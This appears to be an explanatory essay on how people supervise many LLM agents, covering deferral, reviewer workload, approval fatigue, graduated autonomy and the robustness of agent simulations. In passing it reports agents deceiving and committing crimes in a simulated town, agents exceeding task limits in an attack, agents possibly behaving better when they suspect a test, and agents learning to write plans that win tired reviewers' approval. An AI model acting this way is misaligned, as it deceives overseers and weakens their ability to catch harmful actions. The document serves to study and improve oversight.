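Whether the baker should ever take the decision back depends on how the expected cost of the remaining wait changes. Suppose the baker can always expect to wait another three minutes for a reply, however long it has already waited. If waiting always costs 1 coin a minute, the remaining wait costs 3 coins on average, while the operator's answer is worth 4 coins more than the baker's own. The baker should therefore keep waiting, even after an hour. But if the customer is about to walk out and each further minute costs 5 coins, the expected cost of the remaining wait rises to 15 coins, and the baker should decide at once. It should also decide if the long silence suggests that the operator has gone home.

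### Assistants that managed real meetings

Scerri and colleagues tested deferral on their own research group at the University of Southern California. From June to December 2000, about ten people had software assistants, called Fridays, that could postpone meetings, order lunch and volunteer their users for presentations. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. They were far simpler than LLM agents, but they had to deal with people who did not always answer.

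Friday's hardest task was to work out whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but took an average of five minutes to answer a question when at a desk and an hour when using a handheld device. While Friday waited for a reply, colleagues might already be sitting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices, and from asking whether the user wanted it to make similar decisions alone in future. Once it had learned to ask about a decision, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which kept the people in the meeting room waiting too. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another generalised too far from its training examples and cancelled a meeting with the division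 director. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The researchers replaced this version with one that compared the expected losses from whole sequences of actions. One long postponement now scored better than fifty short ones, and asking the user first was worthwhile because a mistaken cancellation would be so harmful. The table gives the researchers' estimates of the value of two plans, in their own units.

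| Meeting | Where the user is | Decide alone | Ask, then decide if no reply comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user takes an active part | In the office | 14.8 | 41.9 |
| Small, user takes an active part | Away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 |
| Large, user mainly listens | In the office | 14.6 | 30.7 |
| Large, user mainly listens | Away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 |

When a large meeting was waiting and the user was far away, asking the user brought no benefit. Asking and then waiting indefinitely for an answer scored far below zero in every case, because the researchers assumed that the penalty for keeping people waiting grows exponentially.

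According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the earlier version's serious mistakes. For most users, it postponed at least half of the delayed meetings without help. These results are encouraging, but the users included the people who built the system, and no comparison group used the old version at the same time. The theory also assumes that a user who replies is right, so it doesn't account for a busy person clicking the wrong button.

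Some users constrained the calculation by forbidding their Friday assistants to move meetings to lunchtime or to act without asking in certain situations. Some also began to arrive a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

### When many agents share one supervisor

Scerri and colleagues also varied the expected speed of users' replies and counted the situations in which Friday planned to ask. The count fell steeply once expected replies were slow enough, and when they were very slow Friday never asked.

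In a population, the agents themselves can make the replies slow, because they are all waiting for the same person. Suppose each baker has a question every 20 minutes on average, and the supervisor needs an average of one minute to answer it. If questions arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time to a reply as 1 / (1 − b) minutes, where b is the share of the supervisor's time that the questions take up. (The formula assumes that answering times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long.)

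| Bakers | Supervisor's time in use | Average reply | Value of asking, after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.3 minutes | 8.7 |
| 10 | 50% | 2 minutes | 8.0 |
| 15 | 75% | 4 minutes | 6.0 |
| 18 | 90% | 10 minutes | 0 |
| 20 | 100% | The queue keeps growing | None |

A baker's own decision is still worth 6, so asking no longer helps once there are 15 bakers. With 18, a baker that asks loses the entire value of the decision while it waits.

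As the street grows, bakers that follow the four-minute rule therefore ask less often, though they need not all stop. If thirty bakers refer only half of their decisions, replies take four minutes again, and no baker can gain by asking more or less often. Although the supervisor is then busy 75 per cent of the time, the average decision is worth 6 coins, the same as with no supervisor, because the bakers lose as much by waiting as they gain from better answers.

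This happens because each baker considers its own wait but ignores the delay its question causes for others. The operator can prevent this by rationing questions. If the thirty bakers refer only a third of their decisions, the supervisor is busy half the time and replies take two minutes. Each referred decision is then worth 8 coins instead of 6. With 30 referrals an hour, the supervisor adds 60 coins an hour, the most one supervisor can add in this example. The gain would be larger if the bakers saved their questions for decisions where the supervisor's knowledge matters most. A central agent could also answer the easier questions.

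An operator who watches only the number of requests could easily misread a fall. The bakers may have become more competent, or they may no longer expect an answer in time.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers in robotics call the number of robots that one person can effectively control the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two durations. The neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working properly again. The formula is

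fan-out = 1 + (neglect time / interaction time).

If each agent can work alone for nine minutes and each interaction with the supervisor takes one minute, one person can supervise ten agents. While one agent works alone, the supervisor attends to the other nine.

This leaves the supervisor with no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in the example should have only seven agents.

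Cummings and Mitchell also point out that the formula leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for help while the supervisor is busy with another robot or has not noticed the problem. They add this waiting time to the interaction time. If an agent waits two minutes on average, the fan-out in the example falls from ten to 1 + 9/3, or four.

They estimated this effect by simulating a military mission in which one person supervises several uncrewed aircraft. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed attention. Even when a highly automated system needed the operator only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. Automation can shorten the queue for the supervisor's attention, but it doesn't ensure that the supervisor notices a problem.

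Giving agents more autonomy doesn't always let one person supervise more of them. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time but takes its instructions in formal logic. Writing the instructions could easily take more time than the robot's independence saves. With LLM agents, the extra work may come afterwards. Suppose the supervisor leaves each baker alone for an hour instead of nine minutes, but then needs ten minutes to read the letters it wrote and the contracts it signed. The fan-out is 1 + 60/10, or seven, down from ten when the bakers had less freedom.

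The interaction time is also hard to measure because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculated it from measurements of how many robots people could control and how long the robots stayed active. For example, if a supervisor can manage at most four agents that each work alone for nine minutes, the formula implies that an interaction takes three minutes, however quickly the supervisor types.

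People may also misjudge how long an agent can work alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can, and find that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people handle. If an agent can work alone for nine minutes but its supervisor trusts it for only four, the fan-out falls from ten to five. If the supervisor trusts it for 19, the agent may do poor work for the last ten.

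The formula treats agents as independent, which is a bigger problem in a simulated society than with robots that work in separate places. If one baker cuts its price and the other nine react, all ten may need attention in the same minute. The supervisor reaches the last one nine minutes later, by which time its customers may have gone elsewhere. A fan-out of ten therefore describes an average hour and is a poor guide to how many agents one person can supervise when something goes wrong.

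### A review budget

The larger the population, the more strictly the operator has to ration reviews. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes this change as a shift from issuing commands to allocating attention. The amount of attention required is fairly easy to calculate.

Suppose a thousand agents each take 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. Together the agents take 60,000 actions an hour, and one reviewer can check 120, so checking everything would fully occupy 500 reviewers.

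If a program refers only 1 per cent of actions for review, the reviewers receive 600 an hour, enough to fully occupy five people. But referrals arrive unevenly, and a team with no spare time can never clear the backlog from a busy spell, so the operator needs at least six reviewers to stop the queue growing. Each of the six would be busy 83 per cent of the time, and performance suffers at 70 per cent. The operator would need eight reviewers to get below that level.

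Suppose that 6 of the 60,000 actions are harmful. The program refers 80 per cent of the harmful actions to the reviewers, who stop 90 per cent of those.

| What happens to the harmful actions | Number per hour |
|---|---|
| The program fails to refer them | 1.20 |
| The program refers them, but reviewers approve them | 0.48 |
| Reviewers stop them | 4.32 |

About 1.7 harmful actions an hour get through, or 40 a day. Perfect reviewers would reduce this only to 1.2 an hour, because most of the harmful actions that get through are never referred to them. Choosing which actions to refer at random would be almost useless, because a random 1 per cent of actions would include only 1 per cent of the harmful ones, or about one every 17 hours.

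Referring more actions to reviewers can let more harmful ones through. Suppose the program refers 2 per cent of actions and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones instead of 80. If the reviewers still stop 90 per cent of the harmful actions they see, the number that get through falls to about 1.1 an hour. But the same reviewers now have twice as many cases. If they rush and stop only 70 per cent, about 2.2 an hour get through, which is more than before. Referring more actions helps only if the reviewers continue to stop more than 80 per cent of the harmful ones they see.

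The operator of a simulation can pause the clock during each review, so the agents lose no simulated time while they wait. But this doesn't reduce the reviewers' work. One person would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to check every action in one simulated hour. Checking 1 per cent of the actions would take five hours.

Reviewers can also save time by checking related actions together. If a reviewer can check a batch of 20 actions in two minutes, checking everything would take 100 people instead of 500. But the agents have usually carried out the actions by then, so batch review suits price changes, which they can reverse the next day, better than the purchase of a rival's shop.

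In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that review should come before an action if it has serious consequences, is hard to reverse, involves high uncertainty or affects other people. A review after a payment has gone through, they say, records consent too late. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, including 46 research papers. They found that 37 documents clearly described how the system records what agents do, but only six clearly described where it stops for a check. Developers may use checks that they don't describe in public, and Shi and DiFranzo did not choose a representative sample. Still, a record of every action is a poor substitute for a well-placed check, because somebody has to read it and may do so too late.

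Referral also depends on agents staying within the limits of their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had exceeded those limits. For the most dangerous actions, an enforced limit is probably safer than a review, and it uses none of the reviewers' time.

### How supervisors behave

The 90 per cent figure in the review budget is an assumption and may be optimistic. Fewer than five of the 600 actions that reviewers see each hour are harmful, so someone who approved everything without reading it would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. With six reviewers, each person reviews about a hundred actions an hour and sees a harmful one roughly every 75 minutes.

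*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people supervise automated systems. It describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and to agree with a recommendation more readily if they see it before forming their own opinion. In one study the paper cites, experienced software developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

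They also argue that supervision becomes harder the longer people do it. When a system handles the routine work, its supervisors get less practice at the task and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens and they are most needed. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. A supervisor who has not set the price of bread for a year may not recognise a bad price, and a newcomer who has only approved prices may never have learned to set one.

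The evidence for approval fatigue is more direct than the evidence for lasting damage to people's skills. Users of coding agents describe long approval sessions as tedious and hard to concentrate on. One of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite on mental effects found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, a very different task from reviewing the actions of a thousand agents. Their paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own, so it doesn't measure how many harmful actions a reviewer would miss after six hours of work.

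An operator can measure how often reviewers stop errors by planting known errors among the actions they see. If reviewers stop 90 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. This is easy and safe in a simulation, because the simulator can discard a planted action even if a reviewer approves it. The planted errors need to be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will make the reviewers look better than they are.

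Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, among other measures. Reviewers could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, take regular breaks, rotate between tasks, and sometimes do the work without AI. Organisations should also avoid appointing reviewers who benefit when an action goes ahead. These measures can require more staff. If a review takes 45 seconds instead of 30, work that fully occupied five reviewers needs seven and a half. Checking how carefully people review is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results for other purposes.

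Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the supervisor has to keep in mind. They add that agents' capabilities may change too quickly for people to adjust. They make a convincing case that the task is difficult, but they don't show that training and experience wouldn't help.

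Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they would help, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or make an agent seem more trustworthy than it is. The problem becomes more serious if developers train agents on reviewers' approvals. Tired reviewers tend to approve plans that are short, confident and easy to skim, so agents could learn to write such plans whether or not the plans are good.

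In Anthropic's 2026 data on how people use its agents, experienced users let agents act without individual approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often. People may therefore replace routine approvals with closer attention to important moments as they gain experience. The agents also stopped to check with the user more often as tasks became more complex.

This is a more hopeful picture than Mitchell and colleagues give, but the two are compatible. A higher rate of interruptions does not show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they set their agents harder tasks. Someone supervising a single agent can follow most of what it does, but someone supervising a thousand has to rely on a program or the agents themselves to point out where to look.

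### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

Graduated autonomy is meant to reduce the time reviewers spend on agents that don't need it. Agents start out needing frequent approval, and the operator relaxes this requirement as they prove reliable. The amount of supervision also depends on how risky and sensitive an action is and whether it can be reversed. Besides approving actions in advance, a person can monitor agents as they work, review their actions in batches, or have other AI systems help with the checking.

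A new baker, for example, might need approval for every price change. After a thousand proposals without a rejection, it could change its price by up to 0.20 without asking, and a person would review the changes weekly. Buying another shop would still need approval, regardless of the baker's record.

The record should consist of what the baker proposed, because the results also depend on the reviewers. If reviewers blocked ten bad prices out of a thousand, customers never saw a bad price, but the baker was still wrong 1 per cent of the time. Approval rates can also mislead, because a reviewer who carelessly approves everything gives every agent a perfect score.

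The main objection to graduated autonomy is that a good record in routine cases may not predict what an agent does in rare ones. Suppose a baker agent sets 10,000 prices without a mistake. If these are a fair sample of the decisions it will face, its error rate is very probably below 0.03 per cent. But suppose only ten of the 10,000 came during an emergency such as a flood. An agent that fails in one emergency out of four would still get all ten right about 6 per cent of the time, so the record does not rule out a failure rate that high. If there was no flood, the record contains no evidence about how the agent handles floods, and a longer record of ordinary days would not provide any.

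Friday's first version ran into this problem when it cancelled the meeting with the division director. The all-Claude town in Emergence World also had a spotless record for nine days before the first suspected deceptions appeared.

Another example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop from an office vending machine. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the agent lost money at first but did much better in Anthropic's offices some months later, with improved models and a second agent as its chief executive. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. One shop is only an anecdote, but the agent's improved results did not carry over to a different group of customers, which is a fairly ordinary change.

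An agent's record is still useful, but these cases suggest that an operator should extend trust to one kind of action in one kind of situation at a time. A baker trusted to set prices on ordinary days should still need approval to set them during a flood or to negotiate with a supplier. The operator should also require approval again after replacing the baker's model, since the old model produced the record.

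Relaxing approvals also affects the supervisors. If the baker stops asking about ordinary prices, its supervisor sees only the unusual cases and has less experience to draw on when judging them. Asking the supervisor to set prices unaided occasionally, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for maintaining skills, would take some of the time that graduated autonomy saves.

In a simulation, the operator can stage rare events instead of waiting for them. Finding no mistakes in 300 staged floods would indicate an error rate below about 1 per cent for floods of that kind. The supervisors can practise on the same floods, and the operator can measure how often they correct a bad decision and how often they overrule a good one. These tests would not cover floods that nobody thought to stage.

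## What a simulated population can and cannot establish

To attribute a collective result to autonomy, an experimenter has to change only the autonomy setting, run each version many times, and compare the difference between versions with the ordinary variation between runs. If simulated bakers handle a staged flood badly after the operator stops approving their prices, the lack of approvals may be the cause, but the bakers might have failed with approvals too, or might do well in another run of the same flood.

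### Changing one setting

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether letting ten LLM bakers write to one another raises the price of bread. Five runs without letters end with prices of 2.30, 2.40, 2.50, 2.60 and 2.70. Five runs with letters end at 2.50, 2.60, 2.70, 2.80 and 2.90, which is 0.20 higher on average. With only one run of each version, the experimenter would have had a 24 per cent chance of seeing no rise or a fall. Emergence World reports single representative runs, so its readers face the same problem. Even with five runs of each version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect is from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.43. Twenty runs of each, with the same spread, would narrow it to a rise of between 0.10 and 0.30.

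The bakers in a town react to one another, so their prices count as one observation. If all ten charge the same price, treating the bakers in five towns as 50 separate observations would narrow the interval to between 0.14 and 0.26 without adding any information. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the whole group as the experimental unit in *Bias Cascade*. They also advise starting with versions that are identical except for the one factor, but not holding constant anything that this factor later changes. Bakers who can write letters may become friends and share suppliers, and preventing this would remove part of the effect.

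The symbolic guidance study followed this pattern, varying the instructions while keeping the tasks, networks and number of rounds the same. But changing only one thing is hard with language models, because a designer who grants a permission has to describe it. Bakers who are allowed to write letters get a longer prompt, which also suggests writing them. The experimenter could separate the effect of mentioning letters from the effect of sending them by adding a third version, in which the prompt describes letters but says that the post office is closed.

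Because the four settings can interact, a result about one setting also holds only for the values at which the other three were fixed. Testing all 16 combinations 20 times each would take 320 runs.

### A persona as a paragraph, a list or a table

A prompt's layout can have a larger effect than most of the settings a designer means to study. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent, and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table, and ran each version 30 times.

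Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when given the paragraph, 23.0 per cent when given the list and 97.0 per cent when given the table. The list and the table use almost the same words, so wording is unlikely to explain the difference in cooperation between them.

The researchers also had single agents play against four fixed programs to find out what interaction contributed. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one copied its opponent's last move. The table shows how many percentage points the format moved cooperation, whether up or down.

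| Model | Paragraph or list, against programs | Paragraph or list, two copies | Paragraph or table, against programs | Paragraph or table, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

For GPT-5.2, interaction almost tripled the effect of the list and nearly eliminated the effect of the table. An operator who tested these agents one at a time would have expected the table to reduce cooperation more than the list, but the list reduced it more when the agents interacted. Repetition could plausibly explain both results, because retaliation can prolong the effect of one early defection, while agents that open by cooperating have nothing to retaliate against. If so, a format's effect depends heavily on how it changes the first few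 moves.

Games against a program differ from games between agents in more than interaction, though. Only one player has the altered persona when the opponent is a program, while both have it when two agents play. The prompts also describe the program as following a fixed policy, and the opposing agent as another model with the same prompt framing. An agent that expects its opponent to reason as it does has an extra reason to cooperate, so the second description may account for some of the amplification and damping.

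The description of the game also affected cooperation. In a separate experiment with the paragraph persona, describing the actions in moral terms raised cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 19.3 points, so cooperation under the standard description was at most 80.7 per cent. Yet agents with the same persona had cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time in the first experiment, which apparently used slightly different wording for the same rules. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier moves shifted cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

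The researchers also simulated a social network of 100 agents for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion on AI regulation and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. When the researchers rewrote the profiles of GPT-5.2 agents from a list into prose, the agents took the same type of action in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions, but responded to the same agent in only 55.1 per cent. They also responded more often to agents with other opinions, and clustering by opinion fell by 0.194 on a scale where 1 means agents respond only to those who share their opinion and 0 means opinion makes no difference.

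The 55.1 per cent figure overstates the disruption because the researchers counted a decision as a mismatch when neither agent responded to anyone. Two runs with identical profiles would also differ somewhat, and comparing them would show how much of the disagreement the format caused.

### An audit before the claim

The same researchers propose a five-step audit as a remedy in a position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Researchers using it first state the claim. They then list the choices it might depend on and decide which of these correspond to something meaningful in the society under study. The list covers eight kinds of design choice, such as the model, the memory and the network, and five kinds of presentation choice, such as format and word order. Before looking at any results, they fix the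 alternatives they will try and the criteria for deciding whether the claim survives. They then report how much each change mattered and give the claim one of four verdicts.

A claim is *robust* if it survives every change tested, and *scope-limited* if it holds only under some of the meaningful conditions. It is *implementation-sensitive* if choices that should be irrelevant substantially change the conclusion, and *inconclusive* if the tests cannot determine whether it holds. Stronger claims need wider tests, so a researcher who only wants to suggest a hypothesis should check that it doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model, while advice on public policy requires the most extensive audit.

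When Ye and colleagues audited their own simulations, they found that the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably was implementation-sensitive. The claim that the social network produces echo chambers was inconclusive because they had not specified how much clustering counts as an echo chamber, although their own third step requires such a criterion. The position paper gives one clear example of a meaningful condition. When the starting network linked like-minded agents slightly more often, the share of interactions between agents of the same opinion rose from 46.2 to about 54 per cent, so agents went from mostly meeting agents who disagreed with them to mostly meeting agents who agreed.

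The two papers report different effects for the same design choices. In the position paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened clustering, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In *The Butterfly Effect*, activity had a clear effect and the number of posts had almost none. The position paper's result for posts may be due to chance, because it made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, or the two set-ups may have differed. The position paper also reports that the persona's format had essentially no effect on DeepSeek, based on a difference of about 1 point between a paragraph and a list. Writing the persona as a table lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by 7.7 points, so a model that is barely affected by one change of format may still be affected by another.

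A thorough audit takes a lot of computation. Testing the original version and one alternative for each of the 13 kinds of choice, with 30 runs per version on each of four models, would take 1,680 runs. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim and say which ones they left out. This is sensible, but their conflicting results suggest that researchers can't always tell in advance which choices those are.

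### Testing an explanation

Even if a difference survives an audit, its cause still has to be established. If letters raise the price of bread, the bakers may have agreed on a price, or the letters may have distracted them from cutting prices. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RePair for testing such explanations.

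The experimenter first builds a baseline world in which the relevant actions occur and the outcome can move in either direction. If no baker changes a price, for example, no setting will appear to affect price wars. The experimenter then writes the proposed mechanism as a one-sentence rule for the agents, predicts its effect, and prepares several wordings of the rule. Next, the experimenter compares runs with and without the rule, keeping everything else the same. Finally, the experimenter reads the record of the agents' actions to see whether the effect came about in the predicted way.

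Liu and colleagues tested 23 one-sentence rules in four simulated worlds covering segregation, contributions to a shared fund, polarisation and the spread of cooperation. For 12 rules, the 90 per cent interval for the effect lay entirely in the predicted direction. If none of the rules had any effect, only about one would be expected to pass this test, so such rules can change collective outcomes.

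How many configurations are enough depends on the question. In the shared-fund world, the researchers used 268, each combining a model with particular wordings of the prompt. Samples of eight were always enough to identify the strongest of five rules. But samples of 40 matched the full set's conclusions about all five rules only 80.4 per cent of the time, because some effects were close to zero. Different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality shifted contributions in opposite directions, and a sentence's position in the profile could also change its effect.

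The record of actions can rule out an explanation even when its prediction was right. In the simulated world about how cooperation spreads, some rules changed contributions in the first round, before any agent had seen what the others did, so imitation could not have caused the change. If letting bakers write letters raises prices on the first morning, before any letter has arrived, an agreement between bakers cannot be the reason.

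Asking agents why they acted as they did can change their behaviour. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), 12 agents played in groups of four. In each round, every agent received 10 units and decided how many to put into a fund that benefited its group. In some versions, the researchers also asked each agent privately what others typically contributed and what people ought to contribute. Asking these questions raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 units, depending on the model. The agents' answers became part of their later prompts, so the questions were an intervention as well as a measurement. The main results come from small, older models with ten runs per version, but researchers can easily check for this effect by leaving the questions out of some runs and comparing the results.

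### Matching individuals but not groups

Many researchers check a simulation by comparing agents' choices with people's. Zheng and colleagues prove that the choices can match perfectly while the group effect has the wrong sign. Their example involves two people who try to choose the same action twice, such as two bakers who want to open on the same day each weekend.

Suppose two bakers each pick Saturday or Sunday at random in the first week, and the first baker always keeps the same day in the second week. If the second baker doesn't learn what the first one chose, the second also sticks with their own day, and the two match half the time. If the second baker does learn it, a human copies the first baker's day, while a model picks the other day. Sharing the information therefore raises the rate of matching from 50 to 100 per cent among humans and lowers it from 50 per cent to zero among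 models.

The difference lies entirely in how one baker's choice depends on the other's. Counting individual choices cannot reveal it, because every baker, human or model, opens on Saturday half the time in both weeks, with or without the information.

A simulation can also be wrong about how people act on their beliefs. Suppose a new policy raises the chance that people think cooperation is worthwhile from 25 to 75 per cent, and models form the same beliefs. If humans cooperate only when they think it worthwhile, their cooperation rate rises by 50 percentage points. A model trained to be agreeable might cooperate regardless, and the policy would then appear to have no effect.

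These proofs show that such failures are possible. To see how common they are, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark from 30 classic experiments on human groups. A model either predicted the direction of each effect directly or played the participants in a simulation. The best scores for getting the direction right were 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation. Experiments with longer chains of cause and effect tended to score lower. The researchers expected this if errors accumulate, but longer experiments may also be harder for other reasons.

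### A claim about human freedom

Some conclusions about autonomy come from simulations without language models. *Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) describes an agent-based model with four types of agent, which the designer coded in advance. Cooperators support the group, defectors pursue their own gain, super-reciprocators amplify cooperation, and free riders exploit the efforts of others. Across 157,097 iterations, cooperation lasted only when resources exceeded a threshold. Sparse populations reached a strong consensus, while dense ones fragmented. Yet an index of how closely the agents' behaviour converged stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in all conditions, which is hard to reconcile with that difference unless another of the study's 12 measures captured it.

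The model can show that, under these coded rules, the environment helps determine whether cooperation survives. It provides much less evidence about autonomy, because the reported interventions changed things like the network but did not vary how many decisions the agents made rather than a person.

In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, an essay about the study, Monasterio Astobiza draws a much broader conclusion. He argues that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at aligning and optimising. He links this to what Ajeya Cotra calls the "obsolescence regime", in which AI systems marginalise human judgement. He recommends letting systems regulate themselves within boundaries that preserve human oversight.

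He may be right, and he also cites research on AI systems that screen job applicants. But the simulation supports the conclusion only by analogy, since it contains no people whose decisions the agents could take over. The essay also uses "alignment" both for agents behaving alike and for AI systems following human values, and a population could easily have one without the other. The paper's abstract is more cautious and warns against mistaking rule-based patterns for real intelligence. A direct test would need simulated people with preferences of their own. The experimenter could then vary the share of decisions those people make and measure how often they get the outcome they want.

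### People or AI agents

Whether a mismatch with humans matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. A researcher may use LLM agents to predict how people would behave, or to learn how AI agents behave. The model baker that always avoids the other baker's opening day is useless for predicting how human bakers would behave, but someone who plans to run real shops with LLM agents needs to know about this habit.

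Sensitivity to the prompt is a problem for both purposes, but in different ways. People don't have a persona format, so a finding about human cooperation that depends on one is probably an artefact. For AI agents, the format is part of the system the operator will run, so the audit could reasonably treat it as a meaningful condition. The 23.0 per cent result is useful to an operator who intends to write personas as lists, but it doesn't support a general claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate or that they don't.

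### From the simulation to deployment

Results about AI agents also need to hold outside the simulation, where the agents' actions have real consequences. Agents may behave differently if they treat the simulated world as a game. The standard instructions in the experiments by Ye and colleagues name the Prisoner's Dilemma, which models have almost certainly seen in training. When the researchers left out the name and described the actions as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated more, even though the payoffs were the same. This shows that the agents' behaviour depends on the kind of situation the text describes, though it doesn't prove that they had recognised a game.

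A simulation may overstate or understate how badly agents would behave in deployment, and it is hard to predict which. An agent that thinks a simulated town is a game may rob its neighbours because nobody really suffers, while one that suspects a safety test may behave unusually well. The crime rate in the town therefore does not set an upper or lower limit on what the same agents would do in deployment. Tests can also cause real harm, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

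Emergence AI responds by making simulations longer and more realistic. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the company compares ordinary agent tests, which are short and consist of separate tasks, to exams. The company's simulation can run for weeks and gives agents live news and weather. Deceptions appeared late in the all-Claude town, which is a reason to run simulations longer, but even a long simulation may look like a game if the town offers its residents an arson tool.

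An experimenter can test for this by running the same town with different prompts. One could call it a simulation, another could present it as a real service, and a third could leave the question open. If the agents steal equally often under all three, the worry is weaker, but it remains because the agents may not believe that it's a real service when told so. Records of deployed agents doing similar work would be a better comparison where they exist.

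Results also have to hold for newer models. Persona format affected the four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma very differently, and even agreement among four models would be limited evidence. If an effect occurred in only 47 per cent of all models, four models chosen at random would still all show it about 5 per cent of the time. Future models are also not a random sample of past ones, because developers change their training methods. An experimenter who keeps the prompts, settings and code can at least repeat the comparison when a new model comes out.

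Some results depend less than others on which model the agents use. A simulator that rejects every price below 2.50 will do so whichever model its baker agents use, and so will a deployed system with the same check. But how the bakers compete once they can't go below that price depends on the model, so the experimenter has to measure it again for each new model.
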